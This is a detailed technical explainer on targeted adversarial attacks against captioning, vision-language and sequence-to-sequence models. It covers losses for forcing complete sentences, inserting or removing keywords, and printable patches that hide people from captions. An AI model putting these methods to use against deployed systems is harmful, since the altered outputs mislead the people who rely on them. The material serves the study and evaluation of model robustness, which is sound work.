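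Zini and colleagues report success rates of 2% to 41% for targeted attacks on four models, and at least 93% for untargeted ones, when no pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest targeted rate, for Phi-3.5-Vision, didn't rise when they allowed changes four times as large. Some of those successes may therefore come from errors by the judge, or from randomly paired photographs that were already similar. Comparing the judge's decisions with human ratings would help to settle this, but Zini and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

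A study with a looser measure of success can still report a lower success rate. Wang and colleagues obtained exact matches in 88% of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, while Zini and colleagues, with a similar pixel limit, satisfied their judge in only 9% on the 3-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues computed gradients through the whole model and targeted stock replies, whereas Zini and colleagues attacked only the vision encoder and targeted descriptions of unrelated photographs. These differences probably affected the success rates more than the choice of measure did.

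## How is a captioning model made to produce one complete sentence?

Chen and colleagues tried two losses for complete target sentences in Show-and-Fool, their attack on captioning models. One is based on the probability of the whole sentence, and the other compares the logits of individual words.

### Two losses for the same target

Write the target as $S = (S_1, \dots, S_N)$, where $S_1$ is the start word and $S_N$ is the stop word. The log-probability loss is the chain rule with its sign reversed:

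$$\text{loss}_{\text{log-prob}} = -\sum_{t=2}^{N} \log P(S_t \mid I+\delta, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Vinyals and colleagues minimised the same quantity to train Show and Tell, but they adjusted the model's parameters while keeping the image and caption fixed. The attack instead adjusts the image, with the parameters and caption fixed.

This loss, like the CTC loss, can keep falling after the output already matches the target. Greedy decoding only needs each target word to have a higher logit than every other word. The other loss, a hinge loss, expresses this directly:

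$$\text{loss}_{\text{hinge}} = \sum_{t=2}^{N} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\right\}$$

Here $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$. The inner maximum is the highest logit among all words except the target, so the difference is positive when another word has a higher logit than the target and negative when the target's logit is highest. Once the target's logit exceeds all others by at least the margin $\epsilon$, the term stays at $-\epsilon$ and its gradient is zero. The search can then focus on target words that have not reached the margin. Chen and colleagues set the margin to 1, except when they tested whether their images also fooled other captioning models.

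For both losses, the decoder receives the target's words as input, so it computes the logits at position 5 as if it had already generated the first four words correctly.

Chen and colleagues' printed formula for the hinge loss ends the sum at $N-1$, which omits the stop word. A captioner could therefore satisfy every term and still generate more words after the target. The version above includes the stop word, as their log-probability loss does.

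### Both losses on the toy captioner

Suppose the target for the toy captioner is again "cat sits". The toy captioner always writes two words, so it needs no stop word.

| Position | Probability of target word | Log-probability term | Rival's lead in logits | Hinge term, margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "cat" | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2, "sits" | 0.9 | 0.11 | −2.20 | −1 |
| Whole caption | 0.36 | 1.02 | | −0.59 |

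Under the hinge loss, only the first word, "cat", still has a gradient, because "sits" already leads "runs" by 2.20, more than the margin. The log-probability loss still has a small gradient for "sits". Its derivative with respect to a target word's logit is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the word's probability. This gives −0.6 for "cat" and −0.1 for "sits", so about a seventh of the total goes to a word that is already correct.

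The total hinge loss can be negative before the attack succeeds. Here, greedy decoding still outputs "dog runs", but the −1 from the second word outweighs the 0.41 from the first. In a ten-word caption, nine correct words could contribute −9 and outweigh the loss from one wrong word. An attacker therefore has to check each term separately or run the decoder.

### From the loss to an altered image

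The change of variable from the first section, $\tanh(w + \text{arctanh}(I))$, keeps every pixel valid but makes pixels near −1 or 1 harder to change. Adding 0.01 to $w$ moves a mid-grey pixel at 0 by about 0.01, but a nearly white pixel at 0.99 by only about 0.0002. A pixel at exactly −1 or 1 has an infinite arctanh, so the program has to shift it slightly inward before the search begins.

The search uses Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable it optimizes. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 steps for each value of $c$. On one graphics card, 1,000 steps took about 38 seconds per image.

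The search tries five values of $c$ for each image, starting at 1 and multiplying by ten until an attack succeeds. After a success, the next value is halfway between one that worked and one that did not. For example, if the attack fails at 1 and succeeds at 10, the search next tries 5.5, then 3.25 and 2.125 if the attacks keep succeeding. An image that needed only $c = 1.2$ would finish at 2.125, so the reported distortions are not necessarily the smallest possible. If every attempt fails, the last value is 10,000.

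### When does the decoder return the target?

Greedy decoding returns the target if every target word, including the stop word, has the highest logit given the target's earlier words. This follows by induction.

1. The decoder begins with the start word $S_1$, just as in the attack.
2. Suppose it has produced $S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}$. It has then received the same image and the same words as in the attack, so it has the same hidden state and computes the same logits $z_t$.
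3. The highest of these logits belongs to $S_t$, so greedy decoding picks $S_t$.
4. Repeating the last two steps produces every target word in turn, up to the stop word, where the caption ends.

Conversely, if some target word does not have the highest logit, greedy decoding picks a different word at the first such position. Apart from ties, greedy decoding therefore produces the target sentence if and only if every target word has the highest logit at its position.

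Beam search can return a different sentence from greedy decoding because it compares the probabilities of whole sentences. In the first section's example, greedy decoding returns "dog runs" after a small image change, but a beam of two returns "cat sits". If "dog runs" is the target, the attack fails under beam search even though both target words rank first. "Dog" leads "cat" by 0.20 in logits, and after "dog", "runs" leads "sits" by 0.85.

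A margin makes this less likely but does not rule it out. At the first position where a rival caption differs from the target, a margin of $\epsilon$ makes the rival's word at most $e^{-\epsilon}$ times as probable as the target's. The rival's later words could each have a probability of up to 1, so the target is certain to be the more probable caption only if its own later words have a joint probability above $e^{-\epsilon}$, or 0.37 for a margin of 1. Ten later words with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, which is slightly too low.

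The log-probability loss gives a simpler guarantee. If it falls below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the target has a probability above one half, and so does every beginning of the target, since adding words can only lower the probability. All other candidates of the same length, together with any shorter finished captions, share less than half of the probability, so the target ranks first at every step. Greedy decoding and beam search therefore both return it, as long as the decoder ranks captions by probability alone. This condition is strict, because the words of a ten-word caption would need an average probability of about 0.93, and the decoder returns many targets with much lower probabilities.

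Chen and colleagues list the three highest-ranked captions in their examples, and their published code has a setting for the beam size. Both suggest that they used beam search, so the proof for greedy decoding does not guarantee their results. Because they required an exact match, an attack that reached a low loss but made the decoder produce a different sentence would count as a failure.

### What the experiment found

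For each experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from the validation set of Microsoft COCO (MSCOCO), a large collection of human-captioned photographs. They used a trained Show and Tell model, and each target was a caption the model had generated for another photograph. For example, the model captioned an altered picture of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

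| Loss | Exact matches | Mean $\ell_2$ distortion of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, margin 1 | 95.8% | 2.21 |
| Log-probability | 95.4% | 1.86 |

The two losses differ in success by only four images in 1,000, too few to show that either is better. The hinge loss needed 19% more distortion, perhaps partly because its margin requires a lead of 1 when any lead would do. Suppose again that a perturbation of size $d$ shrinks the logit gap between "dog" and "cat" by $d$, so that the smallest successful perturbation is 0.405. With $c = 2$, both losses lead to "cat sits", but the hinge loss gives $d = 1.00$ and the log-probability loss gives 0.48. However, the log-probability loss needs a $c$ of at least 1.62 to succeed in this example, while the hinge loss needs only 0.81. A good search for $c$ would remove most of the difference in $d$, so the toy captioner doesn't show whether the margin explains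 the extra distortion.

The failures were often near misses, as Chen and colleagues' BLEU-1 scores in the last section suggested. Their BLEU-4 scores were higher for the log-probability loss at every $c$:

| $c$ | Hinge: distortion | Hinge: BLEU-4 | Log-probability: distortion | Log-probability: BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.252 | 1.50 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 0.415 | 2.64 | 0.515 |
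| 100 | 7.69 | 0.361 | 5.09 | 0.485 |
| 1,000 | 16.03 | 0.402 | 11.15 | 0.542 |
| 10,000 | 23.31 | 0.417 | 19.69 | 0.531 |

For comparison, two captioners describing the same unaltered photographs scored 0.352 against each other. The scores come from only 42 failures with the hinge loss and 46 with the log-probability loss, so small differences between them mean little.

Raising $c$ from 10 to 10,000 multiplied the distortion by about seven for both losses but barely improved the scores. At 10,000 the distortion term has almost no influence, so it probably did not cause the remaining failures. The search for a perturbation may have become stuck, or beam search may have preferred another caption even though each target word ranked first. Chen and colleagues do not distinguish between these causes.

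Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, give examples of near misses from attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell. For the target "A baby is laying on a bed with a laptop", the captioner produced every word correctly but then added "and a cord" instead of the stop word. In another case, the caption ended before the target's last three words, "in the background". The researchers suggest that such phrases are easy to add or drop because they combine freely with the rest of a sentence.

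*Adversarial Video Captioning* (Adari, Garcia and Butler, 2019) extended Show-and-Fool to a video captioner and produced captions with a cosine similarity of up to 0.981 to the target. This score measures similarity rather than exact matches.

### Do logits help when gradients vanish?

Although the two losses performed about equally well, Chen and colleagues recommend the hinge loss for evaluating captioners in general, mainly because of a defence for classifiers called defensive distillation. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a large constant, the temperature, and then trains a second network to match the first one's probabilities. In use, the defender removes the temperature, which leaves probabilities very close to 0 or 1. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks defeated it every time.

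Chen and colleagues argue that probabilities this extreme leave the attacker without a gradient, because the derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1-p)$$

which approaches zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Suppose that distillation made the toy captioner's logits 100 times larger. The probability of "cat" would drop from 0.4 to about $2.5 \times 10^{-18}$, and the derivative would be just as small. The hinge loss has a derivative of −1 with respect to the target word's logit until that word reaches its margin, however small its probability.

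This argument applies to a loss that uses the probability itself, but the log-probability loss uses its logarithm. The derivative of the log-probability loss is $-(1-p)$, which for "cat" in the distilled example is almost exactly −1, the same as for the hinge loss. This derivative approaches zero only when $p$ is near 1, where the word is already correct. In exact arithmetic, the log-probability loss therefore keeps its gradient when the target word is unlikely.

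A program can still lose the gradient to rounding if it calculates the probability first and then takes its logarithm, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. Calculating the logarithm directly from the logits avoids this. Chen and colleagues did not attack a defended captioner, so their experiments do not show whether the hinge loss has any advantage against one.

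### Two objections from Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues criticise a step in the derivation of the hinge loss. Chen and colleagues write the logarithm of a caption's probability as the sum of its words' logits minus a constant. The supposed constant comes from the denominator of softmax:

$$\log P(S \mid I+\delta) = \sum_{t=2}^{N} \left[ z_t^{(S_t)} - \log \sum_{k} e^{z_t^{(k)}} \right]$$

Xu and colleagues point out that this denominator depends on the perturbation, so raising a word's logit does not necessarily raise its probability. For example, if a perturbation raises the logit of the target word "cat" by 1 and that of "dog" by 2, the probability of "cat" can fall from 0.40 to 0.20.

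This mistake does not affect the hinge loss, however. All words at one position share the same denominator, so it cancels when one logit is subtracted from another, and the difference in logits equals the difference in log probabilities. The log-probability loss already includes the denominator. The objection therefore rules out maximising the target's logits alone, which neither loss in the experiment does.

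Xu and colleagues also object that the hinge loss sets a margin for each word separately. It compares each target word with rival words that follow the same earlier target words, although a real rival caption would have its own earlier words. They propose a margin between whole captions instead.

The proof above shows that this objection doesn't apply to greedy decoding. The decoder conditions on a rival caption's earlier words only after it has departed from the target, which cannot happen while every target word ranks first. The objection is correct for beam search, though. In the "dog runs" example, each word scores higher than its rival when compared separately, but "cat sits" is the more probable caption. A margin between whole captions would count "cat sits" as a rival, but the attacker would still have to find the strongest rival. Xu and colleagues look for it one word at a time, so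 they can miss it.

They also compared the losses in an experiment on the same trained copy of Show and Tell, with 1,000 images and 5,000 complete targets:

| Loss | Success rate | Mean $\ell_2$ distortion (pixels from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the target's logits | 52.3% | 1.52 |
| Margin for each word | 65.9% | 1.74 |
| Log-probability | 71.3% | 2.35 |
| Margin for the whole caption | 50.0% | 4.79 |

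Xu and colleagues present the log-probability row as a result of their method, generalised expectation-maximisation (GEM), which they designed for partial targets. A complete target leaves no free words to estimate, so GEM reduces to the log-probability loss that Chen and colleagues had already used. This loss had the highest success rate but produced more distortion than the margin for each word.

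The success rates are well below the 95.8% from the original experiment, probably because Xu and colleagues fixed the trade-off constant at 1 instead of searching for one that worked. They also set the margin for each word to 10,000, the default in the published code, while the original experiment used 1. No realistic logit lead reaches 10,000, so the hinge loss never levels off and keeps falling as words that are already correct gain larger leads.

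In Xu and colleagues' own whole-caption method, raising the margin from 0.5 to 10 lowered the success rate on Show-Attend-and-Tell from 91.6% to 80.3%, with the trade-off constant again at 1. Because the size of the margin has such a large effect, the comparison on Show and Tell does not show that a margin for each word is worse than the log-probability loss. Xu and colleagues draw no clear conclusion about which method is better.

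Attacks on current vision-language models commonly use the log-probability loss for a full target response, again feeding the model the target's own words. Wang and colleagues call this loss a core component of recent attacks on language and vision-language models.

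## How are chosen words forced into the output at any position?

The hinge loss for a complete sentence compares each target word with competing words at a known position. An attacker who only wants "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" to appear somewhere in the caption does not specify their positions. In Show-and-Fool, Chen and colleagues keep the same hinge term but determine each word's position during the search.

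### One hinge term per keyword

Write the keywords as $K_1, \dots, K_M$. The keyword loss is

$$\text{loss}_{\text{keywords}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{t} \left\{ \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\right\} \right\}$$

The expression inside the outer braces is the hinge term from the last section, applied to keyword $K_j$ at position $t$. The minimum selects the position where the keyword is closest to having the highest logit, and the sum adds these minimums over all the keywords. Suppose the logit for "frisbee" is 6 below the highest logit at position 2, 1.5 below it at position 5 and 4 below it at position 8. The keyword then contributes 1.5 to the loss, and the gradient raises its logit only at position 5. If the gap becomes smaller at another position during the search, the minimum switches to that position.

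### Which words does the decoder receive?

The logits at position 5 depend on the four words before it, but a keyword target leaves those words unspecified. Chen and colleagues begin by feeding the decoder the caption of the unaltered image. After every five steps of the search, they run ordinary inference on the altered image and feed in the new top caption instead. A search of 1,000 steps therefore uses up to 200 different captions.

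Greedy decoding picks the top word at every position, so right after a refresh, a keyword's smallest hinge term is negative exactly when the caption contains the keyword. Four steps later this may no longer hold. If the image has changed enough to alter the second word, the logits at position 5 are still computed from the old one. This is a particular problem with several keywords. Once "dog" enters the caption at position 2, the decoder may continue differently, and "frisbee" can drop in rank at a position where it was about to become the top word.

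The loss can also lead to a larger perturbation than necessary, as the toy captioner shows. Its current caption is "dog runs", and the attacker wants the keyword "sits". This word can only appear in second position. After "dog", it is 0.85 behind "runs", so the loss is 0.85. After "cat", it would already lead by 2.20, but the loss contains no term for "cat", because "cat" is neither a keyword nor part of the current caption. The gradient therefore raises "sits" after "dog". As in the earlier example with "sits", greedy decoding then needs a perturbation of about 0.85 to output "dog sits", although "cat sits" would need only 0.41.

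Beam search partly compensates for this. When the perturbation raises "sits" after "dog" by 0.44, the probability of "dog runs" falls to 0.36, equal to that of "cat sits". With a slightly larger perturbation, beam search with a width of two outputs "cat sits", which contains the keyword, even though the loss was promoting "dog sits". At the next refresh the decoder receives "cat sits", and the hinge term drops to its floor of −1. Only the distortion term then has a gradient, so the perturbation shrinks and the old caption may return. An attacker should therefore save each successful image as soon as it appears.

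### When two keywords compete for one position

Chen and colleagues describe a problem they call keyword collision. If "dog" and "cat" are the two most likely words at position 2, the keyword loss can be small even though only one of them can fill that position, so the caption can start with "A dog" or "A cat" but not both.

Suppose the logits at position 2 are 8.0 for "cat" and 7.8 for "dog", and both words are far below the top logit at every other position. The hinge terms are −0.2 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", which add up to zero. Raising the logit for "dog" by 0.1 changes them to −0.1 and 0.1, so the sum is still zero. The two gradients cancel, so the loss doesn't push either word to another position. If each word led by the margin of 1 at its own position, the loss would be −2.

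To prevent this, Chen and colleagues pass each hinge term through a gate:

$$g_{t,j}(x) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if the top word at position } t \text{ is a keyword other than } K_j \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is a number much larger than ordinary logits. While "cat" is the top word at position 2, the gate replaces the term for "dog" at that position with $A$, so the minimum for "dog" has to come from another position. "Cat" keeps its term at position 2, so minimizing the loss can still increase the lead of "cat" up to the margin.

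Chen and colleagues also tested a version based on log probabilities. For each keyword it takes the highest probability at any position, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \max_t\, p_t^{(K_j)}$$

Without a gate, collision between keywords would be worse in this version. The probabilities of two keywords at the same position add up to at most one, so the sum of their negative logarithms is lowest when both equal one half, and the search would move toward that tie. This version's gate sets the probability of a competing keyword to zero.

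### Results on Show and Tell

Chen and colleagues took the keywords for each image from the captioner's description of another photograph.

| Keywords | Hinge: success | Hinge: mean $\ell_2$ distortion | Log-probability: success | Log-probability: mean $\ell_2$ distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| 3 | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

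One altered photograph of a cake, with a distortion of 1.28, produced the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". The attack specified only the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee"; the captioning model generated the other words, and the sentence still made sense. The model's second-ranked caption had a dog and a frisbee but no cat, and the third had a dog and a cat with a toy. In another example, with the keywords "meat", "white" and "topped", only the top caption mentioned meat. In both cases, the output contained all the keywords only because one caption ranked slightly above the others.

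Success with one keyword may be slightly overstated, because Chen and colleagues do not mention excluding keywords that were already in the original caption. For example, many MSCOCO photographs show a man, so if the keyword was "man", some of these images would have counted as successes without any attack.

For both losses, forcing two or three keywords into the caption required more distortion on average than forcing a complete caption. Any perturbation that produces the complete caption also produces its keywords, so the extra distortion must come mostly from the search for a perturbation. A plausible cause is a loss that follows the current caption, as in the toy example.

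When attacks with three target keywords failed, the captions contained more of those keywords as the constant $c$ rose, but the increase levelled off. With the hinge loss, the failed captions contained an average of 1.07 keywords at $c = 1$ and 1.52 at $c = 100$. Raising $c$ to 10,000 increased the average only to 1.59, while the distortion more than doubled, from 13 to 29. The log-probability version levelled off at about the same average. These averages come from few images. The published percentages fit 29 failures with the hinge loss, which at a failure rate of 4.0% implies about 725 test images instead of the stated 1,000.

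Keywords can also appear when an attack doesn't target them directly. In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) trained a network to perturb one photograph so that the encoder's internal features for it resemble those for another, without using the decoder. When the resulting caption failed to match the target, it still contained at least one keyword in 94% to 96% of cases and three keywords in 88% to 91%.

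These figures are much higher than those for Show-and-Fool's failures, but the keywords were easier to produce. Aafaq and colleagues used words that appeared both in the target caption and among an image classifier's top three labels, so the keywords tend to name the main object in the picture. For example, the caption "a dog looking around with open mouth" misses most of a target sentence about a dog and a bottle but still contains "dog". This rule can also rarely yield three keywords for one picture, so the figures for three keywords may be based on few captions.

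### The same loss on translation and summaries

In Seq2Sick, Cheng and colleagues apply the keyword loss to models that read text. These models represent each input word as a vector, called an embedding. The attacker can add a small change $\delta_i$ to the vector $x_i$ of the $i$-th word, but the result usually corresponds to no real word. When Cheng and colleagues searched freely among vectors and then replaced each one with the nearest real word, all 100 of their keyword attacks failed.

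Their full method therefore moves every vector to the nearest real word at each step of the search. With $W$ for the set of real word vectors, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + \delta_i \in W$$

$L$ is the attack loss. The term with $\lambda_1$, known as group lasso, limits how many words change. The usual squared $\ell_2$ penalty would favour many small changes, because changing two words by 1 each would give a penalty of 2, while changing one word by 2 would give a penalty of 4. Under group lasso the penalty is 2 in both cases, and each step of the search shortens every $\delta_i$ by a fixed amount and sets the shortest ones to zero, so most words stay exactly as they were. The term with $\lambda_2$ penalises vectors far from any real word. It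 is zero whenever the constraint holds, so it can only have an effect between projections.

Cheng and colleagues also try an attack that needs no keywords. The output must differ from the original output $s$ at every position, which gives the hinge loss with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{non-overlap}} = \sum_t \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}$$

This is stricter than asking for any change, but the same words may reappear at other positions. One attack changed a summary from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". It counts as a success even though both summaries contain "a", "the" and "world".

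The table gives success rates for recurrent models, with the average number of changed input words in brackets. The summarisation inputs averaged 30 to 36 words, and the sentences for English-to-German translation averaged 11.5.

| Data | Non-overlap | 1 keyword | 2 keywords | 3 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gigaword | 86.0% (2.2) | 99.8% (2.0) | 96.5% (5.0) | 43.0% (8.9) |
| Summaries, DUC2003 | 85.2% (2.9) | 99.6% (2.3) | 87.6% (5.6) | 38.3% (9.4) |
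| Summaries, DUC2004 | 84.2% (2.5) | 99.6% (2.2) | 87.8% (5.1) | 37.4% (9.3) |
| Translation | 89.4% (3.5) | 100% (1.8) | 91.0% (4.0) | 69.6% (5.3) |

With three keywords, the translation attack replaced almost half the sentence. Even a few changes can matter a great deal. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages, the summarisation attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". In another input it inserted "cops cops". Cheng and colleagues explain that the inserted words appeared alongside the keywords in the training data. But a summariser that outputs "police arrest" when given "detectives" and "apprehended" is working roughly as it should, so successes of this type are weak evidence about robustness.

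Cheng and colleagues argue that the altered texts keep their grammar and meaning, but their evidence is weak. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 102 to 352 on DUC2003 when the attack required two keywords. They also ran a sentiment classifier on 500 sentences, and its result changed for only 2.2% of them, but sentiment is a poor test of meaning. One attack turned "congolese rebels" into "nordic detectives", which changes who the sentence is about but may leave its tone the same.

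In a short test, the success rate with one keyword was 17% lower on a transformer that splits words into smaller pieces. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer is more robust, but report few details.

### A mask that hides too much

Seq2Sick also needs protection against keyword collision. Its mask, as printed, replaces the hinge term at a position with infinity whenever the top word there is any of the keywords, including the keyword that the term is for. Show-and-Fool's gate makes an exception for that keyword.

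The difference matters even with a single keyword. Suppose "police" is behind the top word by 0.1 at position 2 and by 4 at position 5, so the loss is 0.1. One more step puts "police" in first place at position 2. With the gate, the loss falls below zero, and the keyword is safe once it leads by the margin. With the printed mask, position 2 no longer counts, and the loss jumps to 4. The search then pushes "police" toward first place at position 5 as well, while no term protects it at position 2. If "police" loses its lead there, the mask lifts and the loss drops again, so the search can go back and forth between the two positions.

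Cheng and colleagues seem to have intended something closer to the gate, because the accompanying explanation describes finding other positions for the "remaining keywords". The success rate near 100% with one keyword also suggests that their program either used a different mask or saved the sentence as soon as the keyword appeared, but the published results do not show which. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text models, has a Seq2Sick recipe, but it uses the non-overlap goal and swaps words greedily, so it does not include a working version of the mask. If the original program did follow the printed formula, part of the sharp fall in success with three keywords could be due to the loss rather than the models.

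### Removing words

To keep a word out of a caption, the attack must make it score below some other word at every position, whereas a keyword only has to score highest at one. The hinge term in the loss therefore changes sign, and the minimum over positions becomes a maximum. With this loss alone, the attack could produce any caption without the word, including nonsense.

In *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020), Ji and colleagues also require the rest of the caption to stay accurate. They train a network to generate the perturbations, using a loss with separate parts for removing the target words, preserving accuracy and filtering the noise. On two captioners, their attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words, with 97.3% and 97.4% accuracy on the remaining content. The caption of an altered photograph can therefore omit an object without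 giving the reader any sign that it is missing.

Another way to remove a word is to target a complete sentence that lacks it. *CAPatch* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) does this with a visible patch that a person can print and wear. It optimises each patch for one complete target, such as "A bird is flying over a body of water", using the same hinge loss as Show-and-Fool. With printed patches covering 5% of the image, 92.4% of captions contained none of 11 listed words for people, such as "man" and "girl", and 73.1% matched the complete target.

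The gap between the two measures depended heavily on the target. On a captioner trained by reinforcement learning, a patch aimed at a sentence about elephants produced the exact sentence for only 60.1% of images, but hid the people in 97.9%. For a sentence about a bathroom, the patch produced the complete target slightly more often than it hid the people on two of the three captioners. This was possible because Zhang and colleagues measured hiding only on photographs whose original captions mentioned people. On the same images, every exact match would also count as hiding the people, since the target sentence mentions none.

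On Show-Attend-and-Tell, patches that attack only an image classifier added words to captions more often than they removed them. Patches for "bus" and "bird" put the target word into 40.4% and 32.1% of captions, but removed words for people from only about 11%. In one case, a patch added a bird to a caption about people on a bench, and the caption still mentioned the man.

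## How are words forced at fixed positions while the rest is left free?

The partial targets of Xu and colleagues specify both words and their positions, whereas a keyword can appear anywhere in the caption. In one of their attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the target fixed "is" as the fourth word and "holding" as the fifth. The model captioned the original photograph "A red and white airplane flying in the sky" and the altered one "A small airplane is holding a red and yellow kite", so the free words still partly described the picture.

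An attacker who fixes only some words of a caption needs a loss that also depends on the words left free. Xu and colleagues propose two methods. Generalised expectation-maximisation (GEM) averages over many ways of filling the free positions, while the latent structural support vector machine (SVM) uses one filling at a time.

### Adding up every way to fill the gaps

Let $S_{\mathcal{O}}$ stand for the fixed words and $S_{\mathcal{H}}$ for the free ones. The marginal likelihood is the probability that every fixed word is in place, whatever the free words turn out to be:

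$$P(S_{\mathcal{O}} \mid I+\delta) = \sum_{S_{\mathcal{H}}} P(S_{\mathcal{O}}, S_{\mathcal{H}} \mid I+\delta)$$

The toy captioner can complete the target "_ sits" as "dog sits", with probability 0.18, or "cat sits", with probability 0.36. The target's marginal likelihood is the sum, 0.54.

Free positions after the last fixed word don't change the sum, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one. The marginal likelihood of "dog _" is therefore the probability of "dog", 0.6. Free positions before a fixed word take the most computation. If the first word is "a", the seventh is also fixed, and the five between them are free, a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{20}$ fillings. A program that scored a million per second would need about three million years.

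If each word depended only on the word before it, a program could carry one running total per word from each position to the next, using about 100 million multiplications per position. CTC allows a similar shortcut for the alignments of a recording. A recurrent captioner does not, because its hidden state depends on all the earlier words, so two beginnings that end in the same word can lead to different probabilities for the next one.

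Even with the exact marginal likelihood, the attacker couldn't tell whether the attack had succeeded, because decoding returns a single caption and doesn't add up the probabilities of captions that share a word. In the toy captioner, the two captions that end in "sits" already have more than half of the probability between them. Greedy decoding and beam search still both output "dog runs", which has a probability of 0.42, more than either of those captions alone.

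A partial target can fail even when its marginal likelihood is far above one half, the threshold above which a complete target is guaranteed to succeed. If 1,000 equally probable fillings share a marginal likelihood of 0.99, each has a probability of about 0.001, so a single rival caption with the remaining 0.01 is more probable than any of them.

### A lower bound on the sum

Expectation-maximisation is a standard method for sums over unseen quantities. It introduces an estimate $q(S_{\mathcal{H}})$, which is a probability distribution over fillings. The derivation starts from the definition of conditional probability, which holds for every filling (the dependence on the altered image is left out to keep the formulas short):

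$$P(S_{\mathcal{O}}) = \frac{P(S_{\mathcal{O}}, S_{\mathcal{H}})}{P(S_{\mathcal{H}} \mid S_{\mathcal{O}})}$$

The denominator is the posterior, the probability of a filling given that the fixed words are in place. Taking logarithms, averaging both sides over $q$, and then adding and subtracting the average of $\ln q$ gives

$$\ln P(S_{\mathcal{O}}) = \underbrace{\sum_{S_{\mathcal{H}}} q(S_{\mathcal{H}}) \ln \frac{P(S_{\mathcal{O}}, S_{\mathcal{H}})}{q(S_{\mathcal{H}})}}_{\mathcal{L}(q,\,\delta)} + \underbrace{\sum_{S_{\mathcal{H}}} q(S_{\mathcal{H}}) \ln \frac{q(S_{\mathcal{H}})}{P(S_{\mathcal{H}} \mid S_{\mathcal{O}})}}_{\text{KL gap}}$$

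Averaging does not change the left side, because it is the same for every filling. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the estimate and the posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

In the toy captioner, the posterior for the first word given "sits" is 0.18/0.54 = 1/3 for "dog" and 2/3 for "cat". If the estimate matches these values, the gap is zero and the bound equals ln 0.54, or −0.62. An estimate of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat" gives a bound of −0.76 and a gap of 0.15, which add up to −0.62 apart from rounding.

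Computing the posterior for every filling is as hard as the original sum, so Xu and colleagues restrict $q$ to a product with one factor per free position:

$$q(S_{\mathcal{H}}) = \prod_{t \in \mathcal{H}} q_t(S_t)$$

Five free positions now require 50,000 numbers instead of $10^{20}$, but a product cannot represent which words belong together. Suppose the fixed words leave only two equally probable fillings for a pair of free positions, "fire truck" and "stop sign". An estimate that gives each of the four words a share of one half also gives a quarter of its weight to "fire sign" and a quarter to "stop truck". The KL divergence penalises weight on impossible fillings so heavily that the best product puts all its weight on one of the two real phrases, which leaves a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. The gap is zero when only one word is free, as in the toy captioner.

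### The two alternating steps

GEM alternates between the estimate and the perturbation:

1. The E step holds the perturbation still and changes $q$ to narrow the KL gap.
2. The M step holds $q$ still and changes the perturbation to raise the bound, minus a penalty for distortion.

The entropy of $q$ is constant during the M step, so the objective becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{S_{\mathcal{H}}} q(S_{\mathcal{H}}) \ln P(S_{\mathcal{O}}, S_{\mathcal{H}} \mid I+\delta) - \lambda \|\delta\|_2^2$$

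Each filling turns the partial target into a complete sentence, and the first term averages the log probabilities of these sentences, weighted by $q$. The M step is therefore an attack with many complete targets at once. The method is called generalised because the M step only has to improve the objective, not maximise it. Xu and colleagues use Adam for this step, clip pixels that leave the valid range, and alternate between the two steps at most 50 times.

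If the E step completely closes the gap between the bound and the marginal likelihood, an M step that raises the bound raises the marginal likelihood at least as much, because a gap that starts at zero cannot shrink. A product estimate usually leaves a gap after the E step. The M step can then raise the bound while shrinking the gap by more, which lowers the marginal likelihood.

The weighted sum in the M step still runs over every filling. Xu and colleagues shorten it by keeping only the three most probable words under $q_t$ at each free position, because they consider the weight of the other combinations negligible. Five free positions then give $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and each extra free position triples the number. Because their graphics cards had limited memory, they fixed words only from the second to the seventh position when most of the caption was free.

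Keeping just three words is safe only if at least one of them suits the later fixed words. For example, if the next fixed word is "riding" and "man" ranks fourth at the position before it, the M step excludes every caption with "man riding", however natural the phrase is.

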